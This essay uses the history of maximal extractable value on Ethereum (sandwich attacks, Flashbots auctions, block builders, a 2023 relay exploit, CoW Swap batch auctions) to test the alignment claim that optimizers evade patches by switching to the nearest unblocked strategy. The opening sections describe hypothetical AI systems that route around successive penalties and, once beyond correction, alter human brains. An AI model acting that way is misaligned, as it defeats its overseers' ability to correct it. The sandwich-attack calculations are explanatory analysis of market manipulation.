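# Where blockchain extraction went after each countermeasure, and what this says about optimizers that evade patches

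## The nearest-unblocked-strategy claim and how value is extracted on blockchains

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a blockchain's next block and in what order. Automated traders compete for it on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for financial applications, and on many of its rivals. Since 2019 the designers of these networks have tried a series of countermeasures: auctions for a place in the block, private channels for submitting transactions, encryption, and new rules about which transactions go first. After each one, some traders gave up and others switched to different strategies. Because a blockchain is a public ledger, outsiders can often see which traders quit and which adapted.

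That makes MEV a test case for a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. When a rule blocks a profitable exploit, does the exploiter stop or switch to a similar exploit that the rule doesn't block?

### The claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, named the second answer in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment. (The entry is undated, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attributes it to Yudkowsky and dates it to 2015.) Suppose that an AI ranks its possible actions by some criterion, and X comes first. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty P, which they believe covers everything of that kind. The AI may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. X′ is the nearest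 unblocked strategy, and P is a patch: a rule, penalty or design change aimed at one observed bad behavior.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 units of utility for any event in which the AI gives people heroin, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and it starts inventing one that is not on the list. They penalize the AI for forcibly giving anyone a psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to hire people, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem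 seems solved. Once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it finds the option of altering human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

Suppose that in round i an AI has preferences Uᵢ and settles on Xᵢ, which the humans find undesirable. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which changes its preferences to Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The AI's behavior now looks acceptable. Then its set of available options grows, and it settles on Xᵢ₊₁, the smallest change to Xᵢ that avoids Pᵢ.

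Under this claim, the relapse comes when new options arrive, which may be long after the patch. A few quiet months are therefore consistent both with the claim and with the patch having worked. We can tell the two apart only after the exploiter has had something new to try. This could make the claim impossible to disprove, since any quiet period can be attributed to a lack of new options, so it matters whether the options multiplied during that time.

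Stuart Armstrong, who suggests in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an AI might learn what a series of patches has in common, gives the plainest reason to expect an optimizer's next choice to be close to the blocked one. The AI attempted the banned behavior because it scored well, so similar behaviors probably score well too. This assumption is reasonable in many domains, but it may fail where a slight change to an act destroys its whole value. There, an exploiter would still switch strategies, though the new one may look nothing like the original.

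*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* restates the problem for AI systems that have learned several goals at once. Its example is a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If the system can generate a very wide range of money-making schemes, some of them will be honest by its standard but dishonest by ours. On this account, how widely the system can search matters more than how much the two standards differ.

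### When the claim should hold

Yudkowsky does not say that this happens everywhere. The argument has three preconditions.

The system must choose by consequences, or by some other test that a neighbor of X can also pass. If X was attractive because it led to a goal, a slightly different act may lead to the same goal. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to check all of X's neighbors. This is true of drugs but not of tic-tac-toe, where a ban on the center holds because no other square serves the same strategic purpose. Finally, the people who write the patches must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is far too complicated for a human to identify every good move, but a chess program has an exact test for having won, so nobody needs to patch it position by position. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a very weak early program that keeps throwing its queen to the right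 edge for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid the right edge, it may well throw the queen to the left.

Blockchain trading seems to meet all three conditions. The trading programs exist to make money, and their owners keep the ones that do. The domain is very rich, because anyone can create a new token or trading venue at any time and there are many chains to trade on. As for the third condition, designers do not want to abolish every profit from ordering, because some of the trades behind it keep prices in line. They also cannot always tell which trades they do want to abolish. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a risk analysis by the European Union's securities regulator, gives the example of a trader who bids a high fee. The trader may be trying to jump ahead of somebody, or may just be impatient.

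From the tic-tac-toe case, Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose only from strategies that somebody has approved, rather than from all conceivable strategies except forbidden ones. A few blockchain designs resemble this approach. For instance, a batch auction collects orders over an interval and settles them at one price, so traders gain nothing from their position within the batch. If Yudkowsky's argument is sound, designs that remove a whole dimension of choice, such as order position, should last longer than bans on particular uses of it.

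Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, largely accepted the mechanism in the comments beneath the entry. But he doubted that any sensible developer would build a system that maximizes an explicit goal subject to a list of exceptions, since such a design looks doomed for many reasons. Yudkowsky replied that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space. He expected that they would, including the approval-based designs that Christiano favored. Whoever is right about AI, the objection hardly applies to blockchains, where traders do maximize an explicit quantity and designers do keep adding exceptions.

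In the entry, Yudkowsky grants that people who obey laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but observes that businesses often face no penalty for following the letter of a law while defeating its spirit. When a law bans a lucrative practice, the result is "very often" a similar one that falls just outside the law's wording. The entry gives no cases or counts to support this. A blockchain market is not a single agent, but it can supply both, because rival programs compete there for profit, the rules changed on known dates, and a ledger records most of what followed.

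### Who decides the order of transactions

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. A transaction is a signed instruction to change the ledger, such as by paying someone or running a program with given inputs. These programs, called smart contracts, are stored on the ledger, and anyone can call them. Transactions take effect in batches called blocks, and run one after another within each block. If two people want to buy the same thing from a smart contract, the one whose transaction comes earlier in the block buys first.

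After someone sends a transaction, by default it spreads from computer to computer and waits in the mempool, which holds transactions not yet in a block. Ethereum's default mempool is public, so anyone with the right software can read what a stranger is about to buy, how much of it and on what terms, seconds before the purchase happens. There are also private mempools, which only selected parties can read.

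The block producer is whoever sets the order of transactions. On Ethereum this was a miner until September 2022 and has been a validator since, which is why the M in MEV, once short for "miner", now stands for "maximal". On a rollup, a cheaper and faster chain that settles its results on Ethereum, the block producer is usually a single server called the sequencer. Block producers tend to put the transactions with the highest fees first, but on most chains nothing obliges them to, and ESMA attributes MEV to this freedom. Unlike a stock exchange, which timestamps orders in a single queue, a decentralized network has no practical way to give every transaction a precise timestamp that nobody can manipulate, so there is no true order of arrival to enforce.

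Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field's history, date the first warning about this problem to August 12, 2014, about a year before Ethereum opened. A pseudonymous trader, pmcgoohan, wrote on Reddit that miners would be able to see pending orders and insert their own trades before and after them. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, acknowledged the concern in a reply. Mancino and Sevim read the post as already establishing that the weakness was fundamental rather than a patchable bug.

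Specialists called searchers do much of the extraction, although block producers could do all of it themselves. A searcher is a trader, nearly always a program, that looks for MEV and submits transactions to capture it. Searchers pay block producers for a favorable position, and when many searchers compete for the same opportunity, most of the profit goes to the block producer. For some popular trades, the payment is 90% or more of the revenue, according to *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation.

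The amount of money at stake is hard to estimate. ESMA reports an estimate by Flashbots, a company that builds much of Ethereum's MEV infrastructure, of 526,207 ether (about $1.1 billion) from September 2022 to early June 2024. This figure covers what validators received for their blocks, so it includes ordinary tips unrelated to extraction and leaves out what searchers kept. It equals about 0.12% of the trading volume on Ethereum's exchanges over that period, which is a small cost on average, but the burden is uneven.

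### Pools, prices and slippage limits

Searchers mostly exploit trades made through on-chain exchanges, which are smart contracts that swap one token for another. A conventional exchange pairs each buyer with a seller, but most on-chain exchanges use a pool. Investors called liquidity providers deposit two kinds of token in the pool, and the contract trades from it at a price calculated from the pool's holdings.

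The classic rule keeps the product of the two holdings constant. If a pool holds x of one token and y of another, and a trader pays in an amount a of the first, the trader receives

y − xy / (x + a)

of the second. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, give the version with a trading fee f, in which a(1 − f) replaces a; on the exchange Uniswap they put f at 0.3%. Every purchase makes the purchased token scarcer in the pool and so dearer for the next buyer. A large purchase also raises the price against itself while it runs.

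*High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways in which the price can move against a trader. Expected slippage is the effect of the trader's own order, which anyone can calculate beforehand from the formula. Unexpected slippage is any further effect of other trades that reach the pool first. The trader cannot know it when sending the order, so they set a slippage limit, the smallest output they will accept. If the pool would pay out less, the swap reverts, meaning the contract undoes it and the trader keeps the original tokens.

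The limit caps a trader's loss but doesn't prevent it. The Defiant's *What is Maximal Extractable Value (MEV)?* gives the example of a trader who would receive 990 tokens in a quiet market and accepts no fewer than 980. If somebody manipulates the price so that the output is 982, the swap still goes through and the trader gets eight fewer tokens. A tighter limit reduces the possible loss, but in a busy market it also means that ordinary price movements make the trade fail. Zhou and colleagues saw this as an inherent conflict between using such an exchange safely and using it at high volume.

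### Arbitrage, backruns and sandwiches

Arbitrage means buying a token on a venue where it is cheap and selling it on one where it is expensive. This narrows the price gap between the two venues, so Ethereum's documentation lists arbitrage among the useful forms of MEV. Backrunning means trading immediately after someone else's transaction to profit from the price change it caused. The two overlap a great deal, and Mancino and Sevim treat arbitrage as fundamentally a backrun, since the arbitrageur waits for a trade to push one venue's price away from the price elsewhere and then trades right after it.

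Front-running is trading just ahead of an order that the trader knows is coming. In a sandwich attack, the attacker front-runs a victim's purchase by buying just before it, which makes the victim pay a worse price, and then backruns it by selling just after. Zhou and colleagues were the first to formalize the attack and measure how much it could earn. They noted that pools make it unusually safe for the attacker, who can use the pricing formula to calculate in advance how far an order will move the price.

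Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, distinguish tight sandwiches from wide ones. In a tight sandwich, the attacker's two trades sit directly around a single victim's trade in the same block. In a wide one, other transactions lie in between, and the attacker's two trades may be in different blocks. An attacker who can see the victim's pending trade and control the order of transactions has good reason to make the sandwich tight, so a wide one suggests that the attacker had less information or less control.

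In this example, which ignores all fees, a pool holds 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 2,000,000 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar). The product of the holdings is 2 billion, and the price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. A trader pays in 40,000 USDC, which brings the pool to 2,040,000 USDC. To keep the product at 2 billion, the pool must hold 2,000,000,000 / 2,040,000 = 980.39 ETH, so the trader receives the remaining 19.61. At the starting price, 40,000 USDC would have bought 20 ETH. The difference of 0.39 ETH is expected slippage, which occurs without any attack.

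Now let an attacker read the order in the mempool and put a purchase of 20,000 USDC in front of it.

| Step | Paid in | Taken out | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys | 20,000 USDC | 9.90 ETH | 2,020,000 USDC, 990.10 ETH |
| Victim buys | 40,000 USDC | 19.23 ETH | 2,060,000 USDC, 970.87 ETH |
| Attacker sells | 9.90 ETH | 20,796 USDC | 2,039,204 USDC, 980.77 ETH |

The victim gets 19.23 ETH instead of 19.61, a loss of just under 2%. The attacker holds no more ETH than before, but about 796 USDC more. The pool keeps the 0.38 ETH that the victim would have received without the attack, and the attacker takes the value of that ETH from the pool in USDC.

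The example so far assumes that the victim tolerates a 2% shortfall. With a 1% limit, the victim's minimum is 19.41 ETH, so the same front-run makes the swap revert, and the attacker is left holding 9.90 ETH without the price rise that the victim's purchase would have caused. The attacker's best response is to spend less. A front-run of about 10,175 USDC brings the victim exactly to the minimum and earns about 408 USDC. With a 0.1% limit, the attack can earn at most about 41 USDC before network fees. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) states the general rule that the most profitable front-run pushes the victim exactly to the slippage limit.

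Real pools charge fees, and Heimbach and Wattenhofer show that because the attacker pays the fee on both trades, fees cap the attack even when the victim has set no limit. The attack can still be profitable. In their example, a pool holds 100 tokens of each kind and charges a 0.3% fee, and a victim swaps 10 tokens with a 1% limit. The attacker puts in 0.529 tokens and takes out 0.635.

In the fee-free pool, only the limit caps the attack. Without it, a large enough front-run would take nearly all of the victim's 40,000 USDC. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable loss in March 2025, when a trader on Uniswap tried to swap 220,000 USDC for USDT, another token that tracks the dollar, and got about 5,000 because of a sandwich. The swap could go through only if the trader's minimum was no higher than the amount received.

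In a pure backrun on the same order, nobody trades ahead of the trader, who therefore receives the full 19.61 ETH. The purchase leaves the pool's price at about 2,081 USDC, while ETH still costs 2,000 elsewhere. A searcher buys 19.61 ETH elsewhere for 39,216 USDC and sells it into the pool for 40,000, which returns the pool to its starting state. The searcher gains 784 USDC, almost as much as the sandwich yielded. This gain comes from the trader's own price impact and would otherwise have gone to the liquidity providers. Measured against the outside price of 2,000, the order costs the trader 784 USDC with a backrun and 1,550 with the sandwich.

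### Four questions to put to every patch

A measure against sandwich attacks or any other form of extraction can have several outcomes, not all of which are relevant to Yudkowsky's claim.

A case shows where a blocked optimizer goes only if the patch reduced the act it was meant to block. That reduction can be hard to measure. A count that includes only tight sandwiches will show a decline even if attackers have merely started leaving gaps, while counting every purchase followed by a sale will include a lot of ordinary trading. Heimbach and colleagues try to avoid both errors by counting wide sandwiches only from bots that made at least 100 of them, profited on at least 60% of those, and used at least a quarter of their swaps for sandwiches.

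The claim depends on whether a similar act rose after the patch. The standard of similarity has to be fixed beforehand, since otherwise anything that grew could be called a neighbor. A workable standard is how much of the old method survives, including the same victims, the same knowledge of a pending order, and the same way of profiting from it. By this standard, a wide sandwich is very close to a tight one, and a backrun on the same order is further off. Arbitrage between a pool and a conventional exchange run by a company is distant, because it doesn't need any particular victim's order. Growth in a close neighbor supports the claim. Growth only in something distant is still displacement, meaning that blocking one form of extraction caused another to rise, but it counts against the word "nearest". If nothing rises even though new opportunities have appeared since the patch, the claim has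 failed in that case.

The patch must also have caused the rise, and MEV can change sharply for other reasons. ESMA records an 8,000% jump in MEV revenue over three days in March 2023, when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank briefly knocked USDC off its dollar peg, and a 700% jump during the market sell-off of August 2024. A countermeasure introduced in either week would have appeared to cause a surge in whatever forms of extraction it did not cover.

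Yudkowsky's argument concerns a single agent that takes its next choice when its first is blocked, so it matters whether the same actors made both trades. Bots that switch from the blocked trade to a similar one fit the argument. If the old bots disappear and newcomers take up the similar trade, the support is weaker, because the market as a whole has shifted but no individual bot has. Blockchain accounts have no names attached, and one owner can run many of them, so identifying the actors will often mean guessing from shared contracts and transfers between wallets.

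The claim is alarming because X′ is supposed to be about as bad as X. A patch that turned every sandwich into a backrun would have moved extraction to a nearby strategy but left traders better off. That outcome would support the claim as a description of how searchers behave, but weaken it as a reason to despair of patches. Searchers' profits are a bad measure of harm. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, competition among 2, 5 and 10 attackers cut each attacker's expected profit by 51%, 81% and 92%, because they bid up the fees for a place beside the victim's transaction. The victim's loss depends on the price of the swap, regardless of who ends up with the money.

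The best evidence for the claim would be if a patch made the blocked act collapse, but the same bots took up a close variant as soon as one was available and their victims lost about as much as before. The best evidence against it would be if the act collapsed and nothing like it came back, even after years of new chains, tokens and tools.

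## From public bidding wars to private auctions and block builders, 2019–2023

Before 2021, when two searchers' bots on Ethereum found the same profitable trade, each sent its transaction to the public mempool and raised its fee when it saw the other's. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) named these contests priority gas auctions and coined the term MEV. They recorded the auctions for nine months from six computers around the world. Counting only the simplest kind of arbitrage on a handful of exchanges, they found that bots had taken in more than $6 million.

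### How the bots bid

The fee for an Ethereum transaction is the amount of computation it uses, measured in gas, multiplied by a price per unit that the sender chooses. Senders quote this price in gwei, or billionths of an ETH. To bid for an earlier position, a bot resent its transaction under the same serial number at a higher price. Only one version could enter the chain, and miners preferred the one that paid more. The most common Ethereum software at the time forwarded a replacement only if it raised the sender's own previous price by at least 12.5%, but a bot could outbid its rival by any margin.

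One contest, on November 15, 2018, probably began with a typing error. Someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ETH and sell them to this person for 0.93 ETH in a single transaction, a gain of 0.79 ETH or about $267. Two bots went after it, and these are some of their bids:

| Seconds elapsed | Bot | Gas price (gwei) | Result |
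|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | A | 25.10 | replaced |
| 1.593 | B | 25.00 | replaced |
| 1.624 | B | 28.75 | replaced |
| 1.679 | A | 28.81 | replaced |
| 4.9 | A | 134.02 | in the block, trade succeeds |
| 5.6 | B | 133.76 | in the block, trade fails |
| 13.8 | B | 8,856.24 | too late |

A's trade ran first and cost about $5 in fees. B's ran later in the same block and failed because the offer was gone, but B still owed the miner about $1.50 for the computation. Both bots kept bidding for several more seconds, presumably because neither had received the new block yet. At the last price in the table, the winning trade would have cost about 1 ETH in fees, more than it earned. Bidding that high can still make sense, since winning at a small loss may be cheaper than paying for a failed attempt. Daian and colleagues put the highest rational bid at the value of the prize plus the cost of losing.

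Most contests cost much less. Over time the bots settled on raises at or near the 12.5% minimum, and the median winner kept 65% of the revenue. Daian and colleagues explain this as tacit cooperation. The bots take turns making small raises, and if one jumps ahead, the other retaliates by bidding away the whole profit. This only works if the bots can see each other's bids. Daian and colleagues predicted that if bids were sealed and losing were free, each bot would offer almost the full value of the opportunity. Some of the most profitable bots left the market in 2017 and 2018 after failing to update their strategies.

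Mancino and Sevim describe how the bidding wars also hurt ordinary users, as failed bot transactions took up block space and the bidding pushed up fees. Daian and colleagues worried more about the ledger itself. Miners are supposed to earn their reward by extending the chain, but if an old block contains enough MEV, a miner may earn more by mining a replacement for that block and taking the MEV. Daian and colleagues called this a time-bandit attack. In one block, a bot took in 101.6 ETH from a pricing error at an exchange, while the miner's reward for the block was 3 ETH.

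### The Flashbots auction

In January 2021, Flashbots launched a private auction as an alternative to bidding in the mempool. A searcher submitted a bundle, a list of transactions in a fixed order that a miner had to include whole or not at all. The list could contain somebody else's pending transaction, so a whole sandwich attack fit into one bundle. The searcher attached a payment for the miner and sent the bundle to a relay, a server run by Flashbots, which forwarded it to participating miners. Bids were sealed, so searchers couldn't see their rivals' bids. Miners chose the bundles that paid them most, and Flashbots could permanently ban a miner for tampering with one.

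In a public bidding war, miners had a reason to include losing bids because failed transactions still paid fees. In the Flashbots auction, the payment was part of the bundle, so if a miner left the bundle out, the searcher paid nothing and the losing bid took up no space in the block.

According to Piet, Fairoze and Weaver (2022), in *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines*, Flashbots aimed to relieve congestion and make extraction easier and fairer. Weintraub, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2022), in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, list three official goals: to make MEV visible, to let anyone extract it, and to spread the proceeds more widely. None of these goals was to end extraction, which Flashbots thought would happen anyway. Ari Juels, a co-author of *Flash Boys 2.0*, was among the critics who called such services theft.

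Bundles were also safer than the mempool for sandwich attackers. Piet and colleagues describe a bot that spent 34.7 ETH buying ahead of a victim. This moved the price so far that the victim's purchase failed, and the bot lost 0.43 ETH when it sold. An all-or-nothing bundle prevents this kind of loss. In their data, 86.6% of all extractions went through Flashbots, but only 43.9% of those that lost money did.

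### What changed for fees, profits and victims

Miners joined Flashbots quickly. Weintraub and colleagues estimate that miners using it had 61.7% of the network's computing power by March 2021 and 97.6% by May. To measure its effects, they searched blocks from May 2020 to March 2022 for arbitrage, liquidations (buying the collateral of failing loans at a discount) and sandwiches whose two halves were in the same block. They found about 1.02 million sandwiches, 48% of them sent through Flashbots.

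Gas prices fell steeply in early April 2021, as Flashbots was catching on, and no upgrade to Ethereum coincided with the drop. Weintraub and colleagues attribute the drop to Flashbots, reasoning that bots had started bidding against each other elsewhere. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and prices began rising again that September, when nearly all miners were still using Flashbots. Piet and colleagues, however, cite one study that found no significant reduction in network congestion and another, by Agostino Capponi, Ruizhe Jia and Ye Wang, that found private channels neither cut transaction costs nor reduced the risk of front-running.

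The effect on profits is clearer. Miners earned an average of 0.125 ETH from a sandwich sent through Flashbots, compared with 0.048 ETH from one sent another way. Searchers earned an average of 0.02 ETH through Flashbots, compared with 0.13 ETH otherwise. The two groups of sandwiches may differ in other ways, but the pattern matches what Daian and colleagues had predicted for sealed bids. Searchers could no longer hold bids down by watching each other, so most of the profit went to the miners, even though the auction had opened extraction to more searchers.

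Piet and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. For 12 days in February 2022, they looked for chains of trades that returned to their starting currency at a profit, and found extraction worth about $6.4 million. Sandwiches, which they defined broadly as any such profit made over two transactions in a block, accounted for 63.2% of the total. Miners received 65.9% of all the extracted value and 72.5% of the profit from sandwiches. Four blocks still contained enough MEV to justify a time-bandit attack by a miner with more than 10% of the network's computing power, and two mining pools were that large. The researchers found no sign that anyone had tried it.

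To measure how much extraction had become private, both teams logged the public mempool and counted a transaction as private if it appeared in a block without first appearing in their log. Of the 99,928 sandwiches that Weintraub and colleagues found between November 2021 and March 2022, 81.1% used Flashbots, 13.2% used other private channels, and 5.6% were public. Piet and colleagues estimated that 88% to 90% of all extraction was private, although only about 2% of all transactions were. Most of the people that searchers traded against still used the public mempool.

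Whether the number of victims rose is harder to say. Weintraub and colleagues conclude that Flashbots increased the total number of MEV transactions, but by their figures, sandwiches averaged about 830 a day in the last four months, compared with about 1,480 a day over the whole period. Sandwiches declined from September 2021 both inside and outside Flashbots. The researchers attribute this partly to poor returns for searchers and partly to the growth of other private pools.

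*Decentralized Finance* (2023) summarizes a model by Capponi, Jia and Wang of whether private channels could instead protect the victims of front-running. If everyone who decides the order of transactions monitored a private channel, users could avoid front-running by sending vulnerable trades through it. But block producers earn money from front-running, so they have little reason to adopt the channel fully unless the risk becomes high enough to drive users away. Capponi, Jia and Wang suggest that users commit in advance to an extra fee to compensate block producers for the lost MEV. Services that protect users' transactions by keeping them private developed later, on somewhat different terms.

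If we treat the auction as a patch for public bidding wars, it largely succeeded, and searchers moved to bidding privately for the same trades, which is a very close substitute. This fits Yudkowsky's claim only loosely, because Flashbots didn't block the old method but offered a cheaper and safer way to do the same thing. The measurements also count transactions without tracking individual bots across the change, so we can't tell from them how much the old bots adapted or were replaced by new ones. The move to private bidding made little difference to users, since a private sandwich attack costs its victim as much as a public one.

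### Builders take over the ordering

When Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022, Flashbots needed a new way to protect searchers' trades. It had dealt with at most 55 miners in any month and could threaten each with a ban. Validators are far more numerous, and some are hobbyists. Any of them could copy a searcher's trade if they could read it before committing to a block.

The solution was proposer-builder separation, which Buterin had put forward in 2021 and Flashbots implemented in a program called MEV-Boost. Searchers send their bundles to builders, which assemble complete blocks and bid to have them proposed. A relay receives these blocks and shows the validator only the bids and the headers, which are short summaries that fix a block's contents without revealing them. The relay releases the block only after the validator signs the header with the best bid. This lets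 a hobbyist validator collect MEV without understanding trading. By December 2022, such builders were making more than 90% of Ethereum's blocks, according to *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025).

Most of the money still went to the validator who proposed the block. Mizrach and Yoshida cite an estimate by EigenPhi, a data company, that validators received 72% of the MEV extracted in January and February 2023. But builders now chose the order of transactions, and they could gain an advantage over one another through private order flow, which is transactions that don't pass through the public mempool. If a builder has exclusive access to valuable transactions, no rival can assemble an equally valuable block, so the builder can bid slightly more than the second-best block is worth and keep the rest.

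Gupta, Pai and Resnick (2023), in *The Centralizing Effects of Private Order Flow on Proposer-Builder Separation*, explain why this advantage reinforces itself. Some builders own searchers whose most profitable trades must come at the top of the block. A builder can place those trades only by winning the whole block, so it will pay more than its rivals for private order flow. The extra transactions then help it win. Gupta et al. consider it futile to ask the sources of order flow not to sell, because selling is in their interest, and favor proposals to auction the top of the block separately from the rest.

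*Galaxy Era* (2025) summarizes a study by Yang and colleagues that describes a similar cycle, in which builders with a large market share obtain private order flow more easily, and that order flow increases their share. Small builders tried to break in by bidding more than their blocks were worth. Partly as a result, only 79% of the auctions were efficient, meaning that the bidder with the most valuable block won.

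The cycle has left very few builders. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Mizrach and Yoshida report that two of them, Beaverbuild and Titan, produce nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks. The data end in April 2025, and Beaverbuild rebranded as BuilderNet shortly afterwards, so current shares may differ. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. It was 1,245 for miners in their last month and 3,186 for builders in this sample.

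Sandwich attacks remained common under the builders. Mizrach and Yoshida count more than one for every two blocks, while figures from Weintraub and colleagues for the winter of 2021–22 imply about one for every eight blocks. The two counts use different detection methods, so the increase may be smaller than it looks, but the comparison provides no evidence that reorganizing the auction reduced the attacks.

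### The relay exploit of April 2023

The new design also required everyone to trust the relays. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) found that relays did not consistently keep their commitments. One failure cost the operators of sandwich bots a lot of money.

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who ran validators, made about $25 million in 12 seconds. They sent out trades as bait, and bots responded with bundles to sandwich them. When one of the brothers' validators was due to propose a block, it signed a header with false information. The relay released the contents of the block even though the network would not accept that header. The brothers then took the bundles apart and published a different block, in which the bots' purchases went through but their profitable sales did not. The bots had relied on the guarantee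 that bundles were all-or-nothing, which held only as long as the validator couldn't see a block before committing to it.

Developers patched the software so that a relay would release a block's contents only after successfully publishing the signed block. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that soon after the exploit, the brothers disclosed a different one under the name "Low Carb Crusader". In this variant, a validator requests the contents early in its turn and then signs a second, conflicting block. The brothers had thus found a close variant of their first exploit, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, but they reported this one together with a way to mitigate it.

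US prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering in May 2024. A jury deadlocked in November 2025, and on November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them, ruling that the government had failed to prove any material misrepresentation. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that the false information in the header did not affect the relay's behavior. Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct.

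Ethereum's developers have proposed a more ambitious remedy, which is to build the separation into the protocol so that validators and builders could deal with each other without outside relays. *Current State of Ethereum's Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation* (Koegler, 2025) reports that much of the Ethereum community wants this, but it also reports fears of collusion and of the chain stalling. Mizrach and Yoshida's September 2026 revision still lists the formal proposal, EIP-7732, among the reforms Ethereum has not adopted. Replacing the relays would remove a party that everyone has to trust, but it wouldn't by itself take exclusive order flow away from the largest builders.

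## Batch auctions and the solvers who settle them, 2021–2026

Flashbots' private auction changed who collects the profit from going first, whereas a batch auction is meant to remove that profit. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, made the case for batch auctions on stock exchanges. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so when a price moves in one market, the fastest trader can still buy at the old price in another. Trading firms therefore spend heavily on being slightly faster than each other. The paper proposed frequent batch auctions instead, perhaps one every tenth of a second, with a single price for all the orders in each.

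### Three orders at one price

Suppose again that a fee-free pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. Ana wants to sell 10 ETH, while Ben and Carla each want to buy 10. If they trade with the pool one after another, the amounts in USDC depend on who goes when:

| Sequence | Ana receives | Ben pays | Carla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 19,802 | 19,802 | 20,202 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | 20,202 | 20,202 | 20,202 |
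| Ben, Carla, Ana | 20,614 | 20,202 | 20,614 |
| One batch, any sequence | 20,202 | 20,202 | 20,202 |

In the batch, the buyers get 10 ETH from Ana and 10 from the pool, which charges 20,202 USDC. Everyone trades at that price, about 2,020 USDC per ETH, so the buyers pay 40,404 USDC in total, half to Ana and half to the pool. Listing the three orders in a different sequence would not change these amounts. An attacker who put both a purchase and a sale into the batch would buy and sell at the same price and earn nothing.

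### One batch on CoW Swap

CoW Swap, which opened on Ethereum in 2021, is the best-known on-chain batch auction. It runs on CoW Protocol, and holders of the COW token vote on its rules through CoW DAO. A user signs an order that states what they are selling and the least they will accept for it. The order goes to CoW's servers instead of the mempool, and the servers put it into an auction with other open orders.

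Solvers then compete to settle the batch. According to Blockworks' *CoW Protocol*, a solver can match users with each other or get the tokens from on-chain pools, other trading services or off-chain sources. Each solver proposes a list of trades and prices, and the proposal with the highest score wins. The score is based mainly on surplus, the amount users receive beyond their minimums. The winner sends the whole settlement to Ethereum as one transaction.

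CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules* divide enforcement among three layers. The smart contract guarantees only that each user gets their minimum. CoW's servers check that every token has a single price within the batch. CoW DAO enforces most of the other rules after the fact, and can punish a solver by taking money from a bond posted on its behalf, a penalty called slashing.

In practice, batching itself does little for most users. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (2025) cites a study that found that direct matches between users were negligible on CoW Swap, and many batches contain only one order. A uniform price can't help a lone order, so its owner depends on solvers competing to offer a good price. In May 2025, *CIP-67* (Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single-winner auction with one that several solvers can win at once, and each winning solution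 now has its own list of prices.

### Where the profit could go

In the example, the solver still has to buy 10 ETH from a public pool, and a searcher who sees the purchase coming can sandwich it. But on CoW Swap, the solver has promised users specific amounts, and CoW charges it for any shortfall. The solver takes the first loss from an attack, so it has good reason to hide the transaction or set a tight limit. In its 2026 disclosure on Blockworks, CoW still does not promise complete protection from MEV.

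A solver could also keep the surplus. *RediSwap* (2024) argues that solvers on UniswapX, a rival service, have little reason to offer more than the user's limit, because any solver that meets it can fill the order. CoW instead pays the winning solver a reward based on how much its solution improves on the next best. Until December 2025, this reward had a fixed cap of about 0.012 ETH, which 3% to 10% of auctions reached. Nikita's *CIP-Draft* (2025), a solver's proposal for higher pay, argues that the cap pushed solvers to raise their fees, because they earned nothing for surplus beyond the cap.

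CoW DAO changed its cap on solver rewards on December 8, 2025, in a reform called CIP-74. The reform tied the maximum reward to the fees CoW earned from the winning solution and added a fee of 2 basis points (0.02%) on every trade. This made large orders more rewarding to win, and solvers with large token holdings of their own have an advantage in winning them.

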